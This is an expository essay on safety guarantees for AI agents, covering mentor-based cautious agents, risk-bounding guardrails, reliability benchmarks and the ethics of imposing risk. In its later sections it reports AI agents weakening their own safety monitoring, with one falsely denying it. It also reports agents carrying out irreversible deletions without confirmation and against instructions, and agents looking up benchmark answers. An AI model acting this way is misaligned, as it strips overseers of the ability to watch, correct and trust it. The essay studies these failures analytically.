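An agent can depend less on its own guesses if it has a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to its mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, some of which held traps that gave a large penalty forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control in only about 7% of steps.

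Mentee explores safely, but it can still walk into a trap while acting on its own, if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to prevent this with an agent that works as follows:

1. It starts with a very large set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. It gives each one a probability and updates these after every observation.
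2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a chosen share, *β*, of the total. An agent with *β* = 0.95 is "95% pessimistic".
3. It scores each plan by how well the plan does in the worst of the models it kept, and prefers the plan with the best score.
4. It then picks one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do. If the mentor would beat the agent's best score by more than a random margin, or if the agent's best score is zero, the mentor decides.

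Suppose a hospital AI puts 90% of its belief in a model where a new drug cures the patient (worth 1) and 8% in a model where the drug kills them (worth 0). The standard drug is worth 0.6 in every model. A plain Bayesian agent would give the new drug, which has an expected value of at least 0.9. A 95% pessimistic agent must consider both models to cover 95% of its belief, so it scores the new drug by the worse outcome, 0, and prefers the standard one. At 85% pessimism, it would consider only the first model and give the new drug.

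Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the one to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody tells it what the event is or that it is bad.

The proof uses a doomsday model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can make this model less probable relative to the true one. If *β* is high enough, the agent always keeps the doomsday model, so any plan that would cause the event scores zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan scores zero, asks the mentor.

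If *w* is the probability that the agent initially gave the doomsday model, the chance that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}.$$

To keep this below 1% when *w* is one in a thousand, *β* has to be 0.99999. When *w* is one in a billion, which is easy to imagine with an enormous set of models, *β* needs eleven nines, and the agent has to take seriously a vast number of ways things could go wrong. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while, so that the true model, and with it the doomsday model, becomes more probable before the agent takes over.

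The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic medical AI would be unlikely to be the first to try a new cure. The guarantee also lapses once the event has happened. It is therefore better suited to preventing a dam from bursting than to preventing fatal overdoses in a busy hospital, where the AI may well see one in its first year. The designers could count "a second fatal overdose" as a new event, but more specific events usually have less probable doomsday models, so the AI would have to be even more pessimistic.

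The agent can still act despite its caution. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Nobody can run this agent in a realistic setting. To make it safe to assume that the true world is in its set of models, Cohen and Hutter suggest including every model that a computer could simulate. The agent would have to check each of these infinitely many models against everything it had ever observed, then search every possible plan for the one with the best worst case. They acknowledge that the calculation is only feasible if the set of models is very simple. But a simple set probably leaves out the true world, and then the proof no longer applies. They hope that practical approximations will keep the agent's good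 properties, which is plausible but unproven.

### How often does the agent have to ask?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid these calculations by having the agent compare each case with earlier ones. In each round it sees an input, such as a patient's record, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round *t*, assuming that none has happened so far. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The chance of getting through all *T* rounds is the product of the payoffs:

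$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T.$$

An agent's chance of surviving many rounds is the product of its chances of surviving each one, so small risks compound in a way that its average score doesn't show. An agent with a 0.9999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has an average score of 99.99%, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds, it would need to reduce the risk in each round to about one in a million.

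Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's, which is the risk added by letting the agent act in the mentor's place. They want this total added risk to approach zero while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of cases. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes the payoffs, since in real life one sees whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

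It can apply those answers to new cases because of an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action was right for one case, using it in a similar case adds a risk of at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two cases. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably needs much the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each patient, and there are two treatments. Suppose also that the range consists of 10,000 equal bands, and that the right treatment in each band is independent of the right treatment in the others. With *L* = 1, the wrong treatment can raise the risk of death by 1 in 20,000 for a patient in the middle of a band, falling to zero at the edges. The average increase across the band is 1 in 40,000.

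The agent treats a million patients spread evenly over the range and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 bands contain no question, so the agent has to guess in those bands, and it gives the wrong treatment to about 450,000 people. Each error is almost harmless, but the chance that nobody dies is only about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000. A mentor who knew the right treatments would lose no one.

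Plaut and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent's rate of asking falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows, its added risk approaches 100% in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. This remains true if the agent knows all the inputs in advance. When the right answers have no structure that the agent can learn, it either keeps asking forever or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. A well-intentioned AI would face the same choice, because it can want the patients to live without knowing which treatment is right in a band it has never asked about.

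Many real problems do have learnable structure. Plaut and colleagues describe this with the VC dimension of a family of policies, which is the size of the largest set of cases for which the family contains a policy to fit every possible combination of right answers. For example, take all policies of the form "give the drug if the blood pressure is above some cutoff". For any one patient, some cutoffs give the drug and others don't, but no cutoff treats a patient with lower pressure and leaves out one with higher pressure, so the VC dimension is 1. In the example with 10,000 bands it is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the proof adds more bands.

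If the agent knows a family of policies that contains the mentor's, the family has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs aren't too concentrated on the hardest cases, then both the total added risk and the rate of asking can approach zero. (If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the proof needs a stricter measure of simplicity called the Littlestone dimension.) The algorithm scores each candidate policy by how often it has agreed with the mentor, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the scores up to date. It normally follows a policy with a good score, which limits how many mistakes it makes. To limit how bad each mistake can be, it asks the mentor when the new case is too far from every earlier case where the mentor took the action it is about to take.

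This is probably the most encouraging result in the area, but it has two catches. First, the added risk doesn't fall as a particular agent keeps running. It is lower for agents set up for longer runs, because they are stricter about what counts as familiar. Second, the guaranteed improvement can be extremely slow. If ten numbers describe each case, far fewer than a patient's medical record contains, the guaranteed rate of asking halves only when the run is about 4 trillion times as long, ignoring some slower-growing factors. The 2025 paper reduces this to about 4 million times.

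The 2025 paper also deals with a more realistic problem, in which the agent must get something done as well as avoid catastrophe, and its actions affect which situations it faces next. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, an agent can earn nearly as much reward per round as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even though it is never reset and some mistakes are irreparable. They compare the agent on its own path with the mentor on the mentor's path. By this measure, an agent that went to Hell while its mentor went to Heaven would do very badly, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent can meet its standard in Hell.

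They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Parts of it take too much computation, and it has to be told the family of policies and see everything relevant about its situation. It also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to always recognizing when a situation is unfamiliar. Machine learning researchers have not solved that problem. A hidden danger would do the most harm here, because an agent that wrongly thinks a case is familiar won't ask for help.

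### A limit on the risk of each action

Another possible precaution, besides asking for help, is a guardrail, a separate check that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit, *C*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using a check of this kind to control other AIs, including powerful ones.

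Nobody knows the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One of them is right, but we don't know who. A majority vote could go wrong if that person is in the minority. If we always listen to whoever predicts the most harm, the true risk can't be higher than that person's estimate.

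Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail needs a rule about which ones to include. It ranks them by probability and includes a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. A small *α* gives a large committee. Bengio and colleagues proved that if *α* is less than *δ* times the probability initially given to the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

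$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{committee}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

for every action at every time. If the data are independent samples from an unchanging source, a single cautious but plausible theory is eventually enough, though the proof gives no figure for how much data this takes.

An experiment tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features visible to the agent, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, and the experiment included 10,000 games for each version of the guardrail. One version used the true probability of harm, which the agent would not normally know.

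At small values of *C*, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no deaths, and a simple guardrail that averaged over all the theories allowed none. At *C* = 0.1, even the cheating guardrail allowed many, because the risk accumulates over repeated actions. By the product rule, an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has a $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%, chance of dying. To keep the risk over a whole game below 1%, *C* would have to be about 0.0004.

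The guardrail backed by a proof was not clearly better than simple averaging. With *α* close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. The agent rarely died when *α* was close to 0, but it earned little because the guardrail blocked almost everything. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like simple averaging. The machine has 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, so a 99% guarantee needs an *α* below about 0.00001, which is in the range where the guardrail blocks almost everything.

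When the guardrail rejects every lever, the game ends and nobody is hurt, but a doctor can't just stop when every treatment looks risky. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later work on such guardrails, acknowledges that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is risky. It also acknowledges that an agent needs a conservative default action, which the ambulance dispatcher may not have.

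Bengio and colleagues list several other unsolved problems, including how to define harm for the guardrail and how to calculate the probabilities efficiently. In practice a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and it would make errors. An agent choosing from thousands of possible actions would tend to find the ones whose risk the network had underestimated, even without looking for loopholes. If it picks the action that looks best among those the guardrail allows, some of its choices will look good because the estimate is wrong.

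### A safe mentor and a true model

The agents that learn from a mentor are only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, an agent that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost certain to avoid catastrophe over the entire run, and that if there isn't one, it may be better to abandon the application. No theorem can establish whether human advisers are that reliable.

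The mentor in these proofs also does more than most human supervisors, because it chooses the action whenever the agent asks. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, the agent asks by proposing an action for the user to approve. Approving an action is easier than choosing one, but it gives less protection. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to find by chance, and may not recognize the danger when somebody else suggests it. For example, a pharmacist who would never think of combining five particular drugs might still approve the combination.

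The agent has to ask before acting, and some current agents don't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash received instructions that went from archiving a limited set of items to deleting on a massive scale. The model carried out the irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation and reported success. An agent following Plaut and colleagues' rule would have stopped if the request was unlike anything its mentor had shown it.

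The other main assumption is that the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's set of models includes the true world, Bengio and colleagues assume that its set of theories includes the true one, and Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family. The Boeing engineers' assumption that pilots would react in three seconds shows how this can fail. A pessimistic agent with even one plausible model in which pilots took several minutes would have seen the danger of relying on a single sensor. But if pilots reacted in three seconds in every model it considered, it could have assumed the worst about everything else and still approved the design.

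We can make this failure less likely by considering more possibilities, though this takes more computation and causes more false alarms. No agent can check that its list of possibilities is complete, since it would have to compare the list with possibilities it hasn't thought of. A large set of models still seems much better than a small one. The assumption may be quite reasonable in a narrow task, such as adjusting the dose of a well-understood drug, but it is much harder to believe for an AGI that acts in the open world, where people keep inventing new things.

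The dam is a hard case for all of these methods. Most of the guarantees describe what happens over a long run, and a dam may face only one extreme flood in a century. No earlier case would be close to it, so a cautious agent would rightly ask the operator, but the operator may never have seen such a flood either.

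## How often do AI systems make serious mistakes, and does greater capability end them?

The agents in those proofs are mostly theoretical, but real AI agents now do a good deal of office work, and researchers have begun to measure how they fail. Most of the tests involve tasks such as changing airline bookings, where mistakes aren't fatal, so we can't read the results as death rates. The tests do show whether agents fail less as they become more capable, and whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

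### Four parts of reliability

Aviation and nuclear engineers care about more than how often a system works on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from those fields to divide an agent's reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools
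- predictability, or whether its stated confidence shows when it will succeed
- safety, or how often it breaks the rules and how much harm that does

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though stronger models have since come out. The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

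Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of the data. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is

$$(2p-1)^2.$$

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds in five out of five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its users know what to expect. This explains why the least accurate agent in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes these scores, was more consistent than all but four of the others, even though it got only 16.7% of tasks right.

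The most accurate agent got 80.0% right. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability improved reliability only slightly. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA.

This comparison is a little unfair to the newer models. An agent that fails five tasks out of six can still score 0.69 for reliability, so the scale leaves little room for improvement. Comparing how far the agents fall short of a perfect score is more informative. The best agent's shortfall in accuracy was about a quarter of the worst agent's, while the smallest shortfall in reliability was about 40% of the largest. Reliability therefore improved, but more slowly than accuracy.

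Most agents coped well with broken tools, but they lost between 4% and 24% of their normal accuracy when the instructions were reworded without changing the meaning. This would be alarming in a hospital, where two nurses rarely phrase a request the same way. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from one attempt to the next.

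Princeton's researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Recent models broke the rules less often than older ones, and most violations were fairly minor. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. But a large gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain in safety. On τ-bench (airline, clean), accuracy rose from 60.3% with GPT-5.2 to 79.5% with GPT-5.5, while the share of tasks without a violation slipped from 94.9% to 93.6%. With only 26 tasks, a drop that small could easily be chance. The lack of any visible improvement in safety is more striking, given how many more tasks GPT-5.5 solved. Another language model judged the violations, and it can make mistakes too.

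AI agents are also inconsistent at ordinary office work, according to Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI. Its *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* ranks 18 models by how often they succeed at a task five times in a row. The best, GPT-5.5, did so on 52% of routine business tasks. This equals a success rate of about 88% per attempt, if the chance of success were the same on every task and each attempt were independent.

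Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough to always be right would also be reliable, but no current agent is close to that on realistic work. They add that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. If one always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its users can give those tasks to somebody else, but they can't do that with an agent that fails on different tasks each time.

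In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan roughly estimate that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings must be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before the distinction stops mattering. An agent that is right 80% of the time would have to cut its failures 200-fold to reach even the lower figure. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to do so, though they admit that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't trust the line because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, which seems sensible but is still a guess.

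### Knowing when it is wrong

An agent that makes mistakes can still be fairly safe if it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. The cautious agents in the proofs depended on this ability because they asked for help with unfamiliar cases. Rabanser and colleagues tested a similar ability by asking each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task.

An agent's calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right, computed over groups of answers with similar confidence. If an agent says it is 90% confident about ten tasks and gets six right, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.7. The 15 agents scored between 0.36 and 0.93. Calibration has clearly improved. On the airline tasks, OpenAI's models went from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 to 0.89 with GPT-5.5. But all the agents were still overconfident on those tasks, most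 of them severely. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

An AI's confidence can be well calibrated without showing which of its answers are wrong. If an AI gets 80% of diagnoses right and attaches 80% confidence to every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but doctors can't use its confidence to tell which patients it has misdiagnosed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that an agent's confidence was higher on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

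Discrimination ranged from only 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent tied for the lowest score with one of the weakest. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.57. On GAIA it has stagnated, and some of the newest models score worse than their predecessors.

Suppose a hospital AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong, and doctors have time to review the 200 it is least sure about. If the AI were less sure of every wrong answer than of any right one, the doctors would catch every error. If its confidence were no better than chance at identifying errors, they would catch about 40 and miss 160. A well-intentioned AI would want to pass its errors to the doctors, but it can't do so without knowing which cases it got wrong.

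The researchers' own work shows that careful people can miss errors. The consistency formula in the February version mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and four readers pointed out the error. The researchers also found that some agents had been looking up the GAIA answers online. After they corrected both problems, reliability still lagged behind accuracy.

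### Half the time, or almost always

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It called performance "jagged" because leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors during long tasks.

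The length of task an AI agent can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, gives experts and agents the same software tasks and records how long the experts take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, at which it should succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it should succeed four times out of five, is always shorter. Both horizons measure task difficulty. An agent may take much less time than the expert, so one with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work alone for eight hours.

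To find both horizons, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. Its usual form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes, so that *k* is about 0.77. On this curve, it would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks that take a person about 38 seconds, and 99.9% of the time only at tasks of about two seconds.

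The curve is unreliable that far from the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Measurements of long horizons are uncertain too. In May 2026, when METR added an early measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

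The trend supports the view that greater capability reduces errors. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR has seen a very similar trend for the 80% horizon. If the curve in the example kept its shape and moved at that pace, it would take about 18 months for agents to go from completing a four-hour task 50% of the time to completing it 80% of the time, about five years to reach 99%, and about seven and a half years to reach 99.9%. Progress may well be faster, but the last few failures would still take much longer to remove than the first.

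The average also covers tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which third a task belonged to could use GPT-5 far more safely than its average suggests, which is another reason discrimination matters.

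People fail at long tasks too, so requiring an 80% success rate may be too strict for some tasks and too lax for others. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models' success rates with people's on the same tasks. By that measure, models have been improving much faster than they have by the 80% standard.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can grade them. The research group Epoch AI instead gave models work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models averaged 65% of the marks on 11 such tasks. Hong (2026) tested newer models the following month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the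 standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of general capability.

If the rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in under a month, so these failures may not be permanent. But Hong also found that the models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, a bias that would make an AI a poor judge of its own plans.

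### Random error or a wrong aim?

More capable systems might also start to fail in a different way. A weak system's mistakes often look random. If a very capable system went on failing, some researchers fear that it would do so by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of failure becomes more common. They used a standard result in statistics, which splits a system's average error into two parts:

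$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg and we ask an AI for it many times. If it always answers 120, all of its error is bias. If it answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half, its average is right, so all of its error is variance. If it alternates between 100 and 140, the squared bias and the variance are both 400, so each makes up half the error. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

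They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, programming, and questions about how an AI should behave, such as whether it would accept being switched off. They generally asked each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared distances with a measure suited to probabilities, but the approach was otherwise the same.

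Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared short and long attempts at the same question, and found that the long attempts were about as accurate but much less coherent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their consistent errors (bias) shrank faster than their random errors (variance).

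Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, honest error deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of dangerous AI. But the study supports this conclusion less firmly than it may appear to, because its models date from 2025 and its tasks had undisputed correct answers. The largest Qwen3 model had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train a system toward the wrong objective, growing capability could remove its other errors and leave that objective as the main cause of failure.

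Bias can also arise without a bad aim. An AI that always believes a certain drug is safe for children, when it isn't, will consistently harm them while wishing them well. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX repeatedly responded to the same false reading by pushing the plane's nose down. This study measures how repeatable errors are, so by its definition that behavior is almost pure bias, even though no goal was needed to produce it.

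Whether an error repeats affects how it can be prevented. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but the bias didn't change. So a hospital could reduce an AI's random errors by asking it for a dose ten times and averaging the answers, but it would need another source of information to find the errors the AI always makes. Averaging also requires the attempts to happen before anybody acts, which is impossible when each attempt is itself an irreversible action, such as opening a dam's gates.

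### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two cases that OpenAI described are harder to classify. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were only trying too hard to finish their work, but the company had no satisfying explanation.

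Over-persistence is a known fault. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* describes business tasks on which GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor. In two-thirds of those tasks, it wrote a wrong value or did more than the task required, such as opening a duplicate support ticket after finishing the job. The other eleven upgrades Toloka tested all brought improvements. Toloka couldn't rule out that a hidden change in how OpenAI was running the model had affected the results.

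An agent with this fault might weaken its monitoring without meaning any harm. Similarly, a builder asked to stop an irritating beep might take down the smoke alarm because he misunderstood how far his permission went. This is a mistake about what the client wants, like buying apples for someone who prefers oranges, but it could kill the client's whole family.

Honest over-persistence is a plausible explanation for what the agents did, but it doesn't explain why one of them falsely denied it, because an agent that believed it had permission would have had nothing to hide. The denial doesn't prove a wrong aim, since language models make false statements about many things, including their own earlier actions, and the agent may have described what it was supposed to have done.

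OpenAI could learn more by repeating the situation many times with monitoring that doesn't get in the way of the task. An agent that only wanted to finish would then have no reason to weaken it, so one that weakened it anyway would look much more like an agent that didn't want people watching. Until then, an operator has to take both possibilities seriously, because weakened monitoring makes the agent's next mistake harder to catch whatever the motive was.

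### Would a superintelligence still make mistakes?

All these measurements are of AI systems that are still worse than good professionals at much of what those professionals do. Some people in the online debate over *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* accept that early AGIs will make mistakes, perhaps serious ones, but expect mistakes to almost disappear once AI is much more intelligent.

They argue that a superintelligence would rarely be surprised because it could learn by building simulations. Most prediction works by fitting a model directly to data, and the model can go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A simulated object may contain millions of atoms, but atoms of the same kind all follow the same rules, so the simulation has few unknown quantities and needs little data to estimate them. The AI could use simulated atoms to work out how molecules behave, then use molecules to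 model cells, cells to model people, and people to model the world. It could then understand new situations from the bottom up.

The one exception, on this view, is that an AI can't safely simulate a mind more intelligent than itself, because running the simulation would amount to building that mind. Supporters reply that a wise AI would see the danger and take its time. If the universe has a trillion years left, the AI loses very little by taking an extra thousand years to work on safety.

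The argument is strong where the AI has all the relevant facts. A pocket calculator almost never adds a column of numbers wrongly, and there is no reason more intelligent machines shouldn't become as dependable at designing bridges or checking for dangerous drug combinations. A superintelligence would also avoid many of the errors that people now treat as bad luck.

It is weaker where facts are missing. The laws of chemistry are the same for every patient, but knowing them isn't enough to identify which patient is allergic to penicillin. People also differ from one another much more than atoms do, so simulating individuals reduces the number of unknown quantities by less than simulating molecules does.

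Small gaps in an AI's information can also lead to large errors. Suppose that errors in a storm forecast double every two days. If an AI measured the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely, its errors would take about ten more doublings to reach the same size, which would add 20 days of useful forecast. Each further 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement, so even an extraordinarily intelligent AI would eventually have to guess.

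An AI will often have less than a minute to decide. An AI that dispatches ambulances, for example, must act on what it knows when the call comes in. Greater intelligence should still make its mistakes rarer on any given kind of call, perhaps far rarer.

### Harder and more dangerous work

So far the comparison has mostly held the task fixed. In practice, people give better systems harder work, and they supervise it less. An agent at the edge of its ability may fail half the time even if it would almost never fail at last year's tasks. The number of people harmed in a year is roughly

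$$\text{decisions} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{people harmed per error},$$

and greater capability tends to raise the first and third of these while it lowers the second.

Suppose a hospital AI recommends 10,000 prescriptions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. A pharmacist checks every one and catches 95 of the 100 errors, so 5 reach patients. The next version gets only 0.1% wrong, so the hospital lets it write 100,000 prescriptions a year with no check. Now 100 errors reach patients each year, 20 times as many as before, even though the AI's error rate is a tenth of what it was.

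The hospital may still have made the right choice. If its doctors used to write the other 90,000 prescriptions and got 0.2% of them wrong, they harmed 180 patients a year, and the total number of patients harmed has fallen from 185 to 100. Counting only the AI's errors would make this improvement look like a large increase in harm. But the hospital could have done better by keeping the pharmacist, who would have caught about 95 of the remaining 100 errors if the new ones were as easy to spot as the old ones.

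Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability as an agent gains autonomy. They point out that programming assistants became popular despite being quite unreliable, because programmers could review their suggestions. Unreliability is more serious once an agent can act on its own. For example, an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

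The severity of errors can rise faster than their number. If an AI moves from prescribing for individual patients to controlling the gates of a dam above a town of 10,000 people, a single error could kill thousands. Its error rate would have to fall by a factor of thousands to keep expected deaths per decision the same. None of the measured agents has improved nearly that much, even on airline bookings.

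## When is it acceptable to expose other people to a risk of death?

If nobody can guarantee that an AI will never kill anyone, whoever puts one in charge of a dam or a hospital ward exposes other people to a risk of death. That risk alone doesn't make the decision wrong. Every car trip slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and surgeons expose their patients to much larger risks. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that society would be impossible if nobody could do anything that might kill someone else.

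One compromise is to ignore risks below some limit, such as one in a million. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that believers in rights could accept this, because they think stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If they don't ignore tiny harms, it is hard to see why they should ignore tiny probabilities of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that any such limit would have to come from outside a theory of rights or duties, for example from the benefits of taking the risk.

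But if a large enough benefit can justify any risk, some people will gain from other people's danger. In one of Hansson's examples, a polluting factory's economic benefit to Sweden as a whole outweighs the harm to people's health. Its neighbors breathe all the pollution but get only a small share of the money.

### An AI that saves 70 people and kills 10

Suppose diagnostic errors in a region's emergency departments kill 100 of its million residents a year. The hospitals hand diagnosis to an AI, and the number falls to 40. The AI saves 70 people who would have died but kills 10 who would have lived. Like the ambulance dispatcher, it means well and can't tell which cases it is getting wrong.

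If those errors fall at random, everyone's annual risk drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. Suppose instead that all 10 victims are among the 10,000 residents with an uncommon heart condition that the AI tends to misread. The hospitals could let doctors go on diagnosing these patients, but this would take staff away from other work and lead to 15 deaths elsewhere.

| Who makes the diagnosis | Deaths per year | Risk to a heart patient | Risk to anyone else |
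|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, for everyone | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The AI, for everyone | 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Doctors for heart patients, the AI for the rest | 46 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |

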